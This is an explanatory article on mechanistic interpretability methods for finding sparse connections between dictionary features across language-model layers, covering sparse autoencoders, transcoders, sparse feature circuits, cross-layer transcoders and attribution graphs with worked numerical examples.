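# Finding sparse connections between dictionary features across the layers of a network

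## What a solution would look like

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by describing the computation inside it. Much of this research uses sparse dictionaries, which split a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces on a given input) into features. A feature is a direction in those activations that is active on few inputs and that people can often name, such as "the word *former*" or "*said*, just after a quotation". A list of every layer's features doesn't show how the network computes later features from earlier ones. To explain that, researchers need a set of connections between features that is small enough to read and accurate enough to trust. In April 2024 Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made finding these connections one of the five objectives of a research agenda called "Sparsify".

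### Layers, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps one vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function that roughly keeps positive values and blocks negative ones, and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

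Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to use as units of explanation. The usual account is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, where one number h holds two on/off features as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h for f₁ and the negative part for f₂ gets both right unless both are on at once. If each is independently on 1% of the time, both are on for one input in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

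A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits the same rarity to pull features apart. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector s, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from s:

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping few entries in s active, either through a penalty or a rule that keeps only the k largest entries. A vector of 1,000 numbers might become a list of 32,000 possible features, of which 32 are active on a given token.

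### Why sparse features do not give sparse connections

Suppose one SAE is trained on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with 32 features active in each on a given token. The direction of each active input feature overlaps slightly with the input weights of most neurons, and most neurons write slightly along the directions of most output features. Each active input feature can therefore have some influence on every active output feature, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections on a single token. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features each allow about a billion.

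Ordinary SAE training does nothing to keep the connections between layers sparse. Researchers typically define SAEs for each layer independently, as *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) notes, and each SAE's loss depends only on the activations of its own layer. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that a feature is usually slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier features, which can't safely be cut off because their weak influences can add up to a large total. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a Python function with 32,000 arguments, which would be close to impossible to reason about even if every argument had a clear name.

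The nonlinearity adds to the difficulty because whether a neuron switches on depends on all the active features together, so one feature's influence can change depending on which others are active. More generally, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionaries decompose the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but leave the mechanisms themselves for further analysis.

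### The decompiled network

Sharkey's agenda treats interpretability as a trade-off between the accuracy and length of a network's description. The weights describe the network perfectly, but that description is too long to use. Better methods should give a shorter description at the same accuracy, or a more accurate one at the same length.

Objective 2 is to "decompile" the network's computation. Sharkey borrowed the term from software, where it means turning a finished program back into readable source code. A decompiled network would run entirely on features, computing each layer's features from the previous layer's without converting back to neurons. To build one, researchers would first train SAEs at every layer, preferably "end to end", which means judging each SAE by its effect on later layers as well as by how well it reconstructs its own layer's activations. They would then train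 a second set of modules to predict each layer's feature activations from those of the layer before. Together, these modules would give the "interaction graph", which shows which features affect which others. Sharkey estimated that this would take a community of researchers up to a year and a half, but called the estimate high-variance.

Sharkey called these modules "transcoders", though the word now has a narrower meaning, a sparse module that reproduces an MLP's output from its input. In Sharkey's sense, a transcoder could be as simple as one matrix with an entry for each pair of features. Sharkey speculated that an SAE-like architecture might work better because it could capture nonlinear effects. Its hidden units would be "interaction features", each representing a particular combination of features in one layer that activates a particular combination in the next. Researchers could then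 read the causal influence between features from the transcoder's weights, without running an intervention for each pair.

Sharkey wrote that Objective 2 could not be completed until researchers could decompose attention blocks satisfactorily, and listed two early attempts, one of them only in a toy model. Attention blocks are hard to decompose because a network may spread one representation over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up a block. Nine months later, Sharkey and colleagues still saw no obvious way for dictionary methods to handle this.

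### A first attempt on Pythia-70M

The agenda cited an experiment on the single-matrix transcoder, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* (2023). Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman used SAEs on the residual stream before each MLP and on the MLP's output in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They looked for a sparse matrix W that would predict the output features from the input features. The agenda also cited sparse feature circuits, a method for estimating which existing features drive a particular behaviour.

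An MLP is nonlinear, so they first checked how much a matrix would fail to capture. They fitted a matrix and a small MLP to the same features, and compared their errors on each output feature, scaled by the layer's size. They called a feature linear if the matrix's error was less than 0.001 above the MLP's. This held for 78% of features in layer 1, 96% to 98% in layers 2 to 4, and 99.1% in layer 5. They called the threshold "sort of arbitrary" and suggested setting it instead just below the level at which noise added to a layer makes the model's predictions worse.

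The percentages also don't show which features fail worst. Layer 5 has the highest share of linear features, but it is one of the two layers where the matrix did far worse than the MLP on average. Most of that difference comes from one feature with a gap of 1.56, while the next largest gap is 0.012. In layers 1 to 4, many of the worst cases are "outlier" features, which fire very strongly on the first few tokens and the first full stop or line break of a text.

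For the linear features, Riggs and colleagues refitted the matrix with a penalty on the size of its entries:

loss = squared prediction error + α × (sum of the absolute weights)

They tried values of α from 10⁻⁷ to 100, looked for the bend in the curve of error against sparsity, and settled on 0.0008. Some of the resulting rows read almost like definitions. In layer 1,

output feature 30 = 0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

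and the output feature does fire on all three words, about half as strongly on "young". The authors read the row as a weighted OR. Another layer-1 row has a negative weight:

output feature 505 = 0.68 × "said" − 0.21 × "said, after a quotation"

This output feature fires on words like "said" when no quotation comes before them, so the authors read it as "A and not B". To check the second input, they deleted the quotation marks, and its activation on "says" fell from 5.1 to zero. The logical reading is only approximate, because with these weights the second input has to be about three times as active as the first to cancel it completely. Lerner and colleagues also report features that are "quasi-boolean" combinations of earlier ones, based on statistics on adjacent layers.

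The nonlinear results were weaker. When Riggs and colleagues inspected 30 hidden units of the small MLP in layer 3, one had a single clear meaning, 8 mixed several meanings, 8 followed the outliers and 11 were nearly dead. They then penalised the hidden activations too, which makes the connector an SAE between two SAEs, much as Sharkey later proposed. This left about 25 of some 3,000 hidden units active at a time, but they were not noticeably easier to interpret.

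Even sparse weights can be misleading on their own, because what a unit computes also depends on how strongly its inputs activate. The paper's example is a unit that computes ReLU(2.1 f₁ + 1.5 f₂ − 4), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If both inputs are about 3 when active, either one is enough to activate the unit, so it computes an OR. If they are about 1.2 when active, the unit needs both, so the same weights compute an AND.

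Riggs and colleagues said that their work was correlational. W can predict the output features well without computing them the way the network does. For example, they fitted the same kind of matrix across attention, using only the features at the current position, and it still predicted many of the output features, even though attention exists to bring in information from other positions. Those features may need little information from other positions, or the current token may be correlated with what attention brings in, and the fit cannot distinguish between these explanations. A reader commenting on *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* asked for other missing details: how many features were active in each SAE, how well the model predicted text with the matrix in place, and whether the errors came from held-out data.

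Farnik and colleagues later tested linearity by intervention on the larger Pythia-410M. They lowered one input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation is 2.5), ran the MLP again, and compared the change in an output feature with the change predicted from the local slope. The two matched for 97.7% of pairs. They had trained their dictionaries with a method that favours sparse connections and also makes more of the pairs linear than ordinary SAE training does. Unlike the Pythia-70M fit, this measurement is causal, but it does not show that one fixed matrix would work on every input, because it changes one feature while holding the others fixed. The product f₁ × f₂ would pass the test because it is linear in f₁ for any fixed f₂, even though its slope depends on f₂.

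### Tests for a method

Five requirements follow for any method that claims to find the connections.

1. Each feature should depend on few others. Weak influences are rarely exactly zero, so any count needs a cutoff, and the method should report how much of the total effect falls below it. The author of *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* expects an obvious gain in readability at under 20 connections or so, and not at hundreds.

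2. The reconstruction has to be accurate, and the model's loss at predicting text is a better measure of that than squared error on features. The dictionaries already cost a good deal before anyone adds connections. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features whose insertion into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model with 10% of the training compute. When each layer takes its input from the rebuilt layer before it, the errors also compound.

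3. The connections should hold across inputs. Different inputs switch on different neurons, so an influence that someone measures on one prompt can be absent or reversed on the next.

4. The method should cover nonlinear interactions. No weighted sum without a threshold can express "A and B together". An average over features can look excellent while missing exactly these cases, and in layer 1 of Pythia-70M they may be a fifth of the features.

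5. The description should follow the network's own steps. Shi and colleagues separate functional substitution, where a replacement preserves the model's behaviour, from mechanistic faithfulness, where the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A replacement can reach the right activations by a different route, and only the second kind of evidence would expose it.

The first two pull against each other, since extra connections nearly always reduce error. A single figure for either means little without the other.

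### Whether a short description exists

Some readers of the agenda doubted that any method could describe a network briefly. One argued that a full account of a network should be about as large as the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, that would fill about 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*, or perhaps 100,000 if human concepts make it a hundred times shorter. Another pointed out that SAEs add features and lose accuracy, which doesn't look much like compression, and that anyone willing to accept the lost accuracy could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

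Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with its data. Because of superposition, a network performs different computations on different inputs, and a record of every computation on every input would be far larger than the weights. A description can be longer than the network and still compress that record, provided new inputs use new combinations of circuits already described. By the same reasoning, a smaller model that performed equally well would not need a shorter description, since it would pack the same computations more tightly.

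The reply explains why few active features and few connections are worth having even when the whole catalogue is enormous, because most of the catalogue is irrelevant to any one input. But it is not yet a theory. When pressed, Sharkey had no formal definition of a network's "parts" or of what it means for one to be "active". The doubters also have some mathematical support. Shi and colleagues review a proof that a layer of width m can store exponentially many sparse features, but that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only about m²/log m outputs, slightly fewer than its number of weights, if it must be able to compute any member of certain families of logical functions. The bound applies to whole families of functions, so one particular trained network may well have a shorter description.

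Sharkey accepted that a complete manual might be as large as the critics feared, but suggested that other AI systems could do much of the reading. How much of the network needs explaining also depends on the purpose. In Sharkey's illustration, an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while interpretability that stays reliable when developers train against it might require explaining nearly all of it.

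## Estimating which existing features drive a behaviour

Riggs and colleagues looked for one matrix that would hold on all text, but had to rely on correlations. Sparse feature circuits, the other method cited in Sharkey's agenda, cover only one behaviour at a time but estimate causal effects. Researchers take trained SAEs without retraining them, pick a behaviour, and estimate how the output would change if each feature changed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on Pythia-70M, and the 2025 version added Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google.

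### From paired inputs to scored features

The procedure starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For subject-verb agreement, a pair might be "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). A metric m turns the model's output into a single number:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The next step is to write each activation vector as its SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed:

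x = x̂ + ε

The sum x̂ + ε equals x exactly, so the model's output stays the same, but researchers can read or change each feature in the reconstruction x̂ separately. They keep the missed part, ε, as a separate error node. In Pythia-70M, the error nodes hold between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the layer. Because the code computes ε as x − x̂, any change a feature makes to x̂ produces an equal and opposite change in ε, and every feature's gradient comes out as zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

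Each node a, whether feature or error, then gets a score called its indirect effect:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, which is too slow. Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of m at the clean input:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. Integrated gradients averages the slope over N points between the two values instead:

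IE ≈ (1/N) Σ (∂m/∂a at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

with N = 10 and α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. This costs more, because nodes that feed into one another need separate passes.

To compare the two approximations with invented numbers, suppose m is −2 on "The teacher", so the model gives "is" the higher probability. A "singular noun" feature has activation 2 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and each unit of it lowers m by 0.5. Switching it off raises m by 1, and both approximations give this value: −0.5 × (0 − 2) = 1. Now suppose a "plural noun" feature's activation a goes from 0 to 3, and the feature acts only through a later neuron that stays off until a passes 1, so that it adds ReLU(a − 1) to m. Its true effect is 2. Attribution patching gives 0, because the slope at the clean value is 0. Integrated gradients samples ten points from 3 down to 0.3. The slope is 1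 at seven of them, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

In Pythia-70M, attribution patching accurately estimated the effects of most features and reconstruction errors but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. Attribution patching can be much less accurate in deeper models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared it with exact measurements on 100 prompts in which the model has to work out who is receiving an object, and found a correlation of 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

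Even exact indirect effects miss redundancy, because they are measured by changing one node at a time. If either of two features is enough to keep the model predicting "is", changing only one does nothing, and both score zero. One alternative is to choose the features jointly by learning an on/off mask over all of them. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes this method and reports smaller circuits that recover more of the behaviour.

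### Edges and thresholds

An edge from an earlier node u to a later node d gets a score in the same units. It is the change in m that u causes by acting directly on d, with every node between them held at its clean value:

edge effect ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, with the nodes between held constant) × (u_patch − u_clean)

To continue the invented example, let u be the "singular noun" feature and d a later feature that promotes singular verbs, with each unit of d lowering m by 0.5. If each unit of u directly adds 0.8 to d, the edge scores −0.5 × 0.8 × (−2) = 0.8, out of a total effect of 1 for u. Any effect of u on d through a third feature counts towards other edges. Both slopes come from the clean input, so this formula, like attribution patching, misses connections that take effect only at higher activations and gives them a score of zero.

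Marks and colleagues average all these scores over the input pairs. In sentences built from a template, they treat the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. In ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, they first add up each feature's effects across positions. They then keep the nodes and edges whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. For the Pythia-70M circuit described below, the thresholds were 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. They had no principled rule for setting these values and chose them to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand.

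### Testing the circuit

The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit C, which here means setting each outside node to its average value over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. If the full model scores 3, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 0.5. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else left running. Despite the name, its ideal value is 0, which would mean that the rest of the model can't do the task alone.

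Marks and colleagues tested their circuits for four sentence types, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", on pairs that they had not used to find the circuits. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early features respond to particular words, and the test pairs contained different words.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes that explain most of the performance | fewer than 100 | about 500 |
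| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit the authors interpreted | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The interpreted circuits handle subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees has". In both models, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. Some of these features promote matching verbs directly. Others work with features that detect the clause's boundaries, and attention carries the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. In each model, this circuit shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to handle the two constructions in much the same way.

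That account is readable, but it covers only about a fifth of the performance. It also looks odd beside the first row of the table, since 86 nodes is close to 100. The first row appears to describe an average over the four sentence types, and agreement across a clause is one of the more complicated types.

The error nodes are a bigger problem. The node counts include them, although each is a whole uninterpretable vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, they severely disrupted the model and limited the performance any circuit could reach. Removing those on attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residual-stream error nodes in a Gemma-2 2B agreement circuit completely destroyed performance. The quality of the SAEs probably explains much of this. Replacing the residual stream after a single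 layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with at most 0.15 for any attention or MLP output.

An imperfect circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a Pythia-70M classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Then, in a method called SHIFT, they traced the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 of its 67 features they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining after the ablation raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

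### Features or neurons

The table's apparently strong case for dictionaries depends on what counts as a neuron. Neuron circuits need at least 15 times as many units as dictionary circuits and explain less, but Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream and of the MLP's output.

Those coordinates are close to arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would give essentially the same network. The MLP's hidden layer can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. There is therefore some reason for training to line up meaningful quantities with individual hidden neurons, but not with output coordinates.

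In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons from inside the MLP, before its output projection. Using integrated gradients, they got circuits about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs, and they found a similar reduction on Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the original comparison. On Llama, SAE features still did somewhat better, but switching the attribution method to RelP (relevance patching) closed the remaining gap.

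RelP follows the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a less noisy coefficient. On the backward pass, researchers treat parts of each nonlinear operation as constants, fixed at their values from the normal forward pass: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor by which the activation function scales a neuron's input. This makes everything linear except the gated MLPs of recent models, where each hidden neuron is a product of two numbers. If those numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its slope credits 6 to both, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit so that the total is 6. On the GPT-2 Large test where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact measurements, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got 0.956 with RelP.

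With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and each score took one backward pass instead of ten. But Arora and colleagues found that RelP only tied with a plain gradient method on average on a separate benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLPs as its units.

The 2024 comparison had therefore put neurons at a disadvantage through both its choice of coordinates and its attribution method. On this benchmark, circuit size is no longer much of a reason to prefer SAEs over neurons, which also need no extra training and leave no error nodes. However, the 200 neurons are all in MLPs and the test leaves attention running, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues had to include attention. Arora and colleagues also suggest that gated MLPs may favour sparse neurons, in which case the result may not hold for older designs such as Pythia's.

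The remaining argument for dictionaries is mostly that their features are easier to read, and the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Human raters gave features in the Pythia agreement circuit an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, and neurons in the matching circuit 30, but those neurons included the same arbitrary coordinates. Hidden neurons can be quite readable. One in the Llama agreement circuit fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another, which activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on assorted Russian nouns and pronouns, is harder to summarise.

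Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a case that other researchers had studied with cross-layer transcoders. They found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 of the most meaningful into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. They concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

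### What the edges leave out

A circuit with few nodes can still need many edges. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 per neuron, to get above 80% faithfulness. They tested the edges only indirectly, by ablating neurons that had lost all their incoming or all their outgoing edges, so an individual edge could be wrong without affecting the score.

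Each circuit also describes only one behaviour on one set of inputs. Marks and colleagues chose behaviours automatically by clustering text by what happens inside Pythia-70M when it predicts the next word, and they produced thousands of circuits. Some of these contain several mechanisms for a single behaviour. To continue a numbered list, for example, the model combines general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that copy a number from earlier in a repeated pattern. But the circuits remain separate, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an open problem.

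Joining these circuits together would not give the decompiled network that Sharkey wanted, because an edge's score depends on more than the two features it connects. The score includes ∂m/∂d, the effect of the later feature on the chosen metric, so the same two features get a different score under a different metric. It also depends on how far u moved between the two inputs and on which other features were active. In the invented example, the score of 0.8 is correct for "The teacher" and "The teachers", but it can't be used to predict how active d will be on a new sentence. Predicting that would require a rule for computing d from any combination of earlier features.

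## Replacing layers so that connections can be read from weights

A transcoder provides part of such a rule because it learns to predict an MLP's output, so researchers can replace the MLP with it. SAEs leave the original MLP between their features, whereas a transcoder feature's output passes only through additions, attention and normalisation before reaching the next transcoder.

### Virtual weights

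Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Each has the form of an SAE, but its output TC(x) has to match the MLP's output instead of its own input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction it writes. An active feature s adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A later feature t takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. Because the stream is a sum, the contribution of s separates out:

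contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (decoder of s · encoder of t)

The dot product is the virtual weight. It stays the same on every input, and only the activation changes.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, feature s has decoder (2, 1), and feature t has encoder (0.5, −0.2) and bias −2. The virtual weight from s to t is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. When s has activation 3, it contributes 2.4, and t has activation 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 if no other feature contributes. When s has activation 1, it contributes 0.8, and t stays off unless other features contribute more than 1.2. The threshold therefore lets t detect when two features are active together, even though each connection is a single fixed number.

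Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much these connections reveal by trying to identify features without reading any text that activated them. They traced one GPT-2 small feature back to a semicolon at the current token and to a surname, a year and an opening bracket before it. They correctly guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Virtual weights describe the transcoder, so they describe the MLP only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it. Dunefsky and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, transcoders raised the model's loss by no more than SAEs did. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

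Reading connections from weights still has two problems. Some large virtual weights connect features that are never active together, which is called interference. And when one feature influences another through attention, the strength of that influence also depends on where the model attends, which changes with the prompt.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a larger procedure on this idea and applied it to an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first changed the transcoder, because models often amplify the same information across several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer learns a new copy of the feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row.

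A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

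λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × a_i)

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the single long vector made by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT and tested this replacement model on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. It gave the same top token as the original for half of them. Errors compound from layer to layer, so the researchers didn't use the replacement model alone to explain the original.

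### From one prompt to a graph

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" builds a separate replacement model for each prompt. This model holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant at the values recorded when the original model ran on that prompt, and adds error nodes for whatever the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) missed. On that prompt, the replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

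An attribution graph shows this computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ (decoder of s for layer ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ (encoder of t)

where ℓ runs from the layer of s up to the layer just before t. J_ℓ is a matrix that accounts for every route from layer ℓ at the position of s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The residual route gives the virtual weight times the activation (apart from the frozen divisors), while the attention routes hold only for this prompt. Apart from a bias, t's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.

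Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning comes next. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix A. The total strength of all paths between nodes is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, they group three features for the word "digital" because only the word's first letter matters.

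Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, reproduced the method on open models. They gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". Other paths run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model both works out the state and uses a memorised shortcut.

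Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. If every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8. If every path back to the tokens also takes three such steps, the replacement score is only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

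On one example prompt, ending in "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoder graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The CLT graph's higher replacement score probably comes largely from its shorter paths, since each step is about equally complete in both graphs.

Good scores don't guarantee a readable explanation. In a companion paper on Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

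### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They usually multiplied the activations of a group of features by −1 and observed how later groups and the output changed. For example, Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the final digit changed, which is consistent with the graph, although the new digit was not predictable.

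These tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention frozen, pushing along the decoder of s almost has to change t by the amount on the edge, because that is what the edge measures, so only effects further down the chain are informative. The researchers also picked the range of layers where each intervention worked best, and they often had to multiply a feature's activation by a negative number because setting it to zero did too little.

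Their broader checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same changes in the original model and the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the models diverged substantially over later layers. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, steered rhymes in four small open models and found that the best intervention multiplied the target word's probability by anywhere from 4 to 10 million, depending mainly on which CLT supplied the features.

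### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but the explanation then omits why the model attended to a given token. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model identified B as the correct answer.

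Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recovered much of what was missing. A head decides where to attend by computing a score from two residual-stream vectors, one at the position doing the attending (the query) and one at a candidate position (the key). When both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i k_j × (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

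Here q_i and k_j are feature activations at the two positions, v_i and v_j are the features' directions, and W_QK is a matrix from the head's weights. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. These contributions show which scores need explaining.

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes still hid much of how the model computed these features.

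The pairs explain a head's scores, but attention also depends on competition between positions, and Kamath and colleagues still had to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. They also switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because with transcoders the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between features. The switch puts the original MLPs back between features, so the connections through them are no longer linear.

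### Whether the graph shows the network's own steps

Even a perfect reconstruction can be mechanistically unfaithful. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input dimension as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally recovered the two ReLU terms. But when one input, with its first three entries equal to 1, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder added a feature that detected that input and produced the whole output. The original layer has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favours it because the input then needs only one active feature instead of three.

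Olah could remove the extra feature by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Olah also noted that an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the network's, because it has to reproduce the network's state after every layer from the state just before it. A CLT's computation can differ more, since it can rebuild a late layer's output from features it computed much earlier.

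*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can go wrong in a network whose true steps are known. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

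The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are both 1 and i = 1. If d changes to 1, only e is active, so i = 0. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four detected cases where one of the XORs was false.

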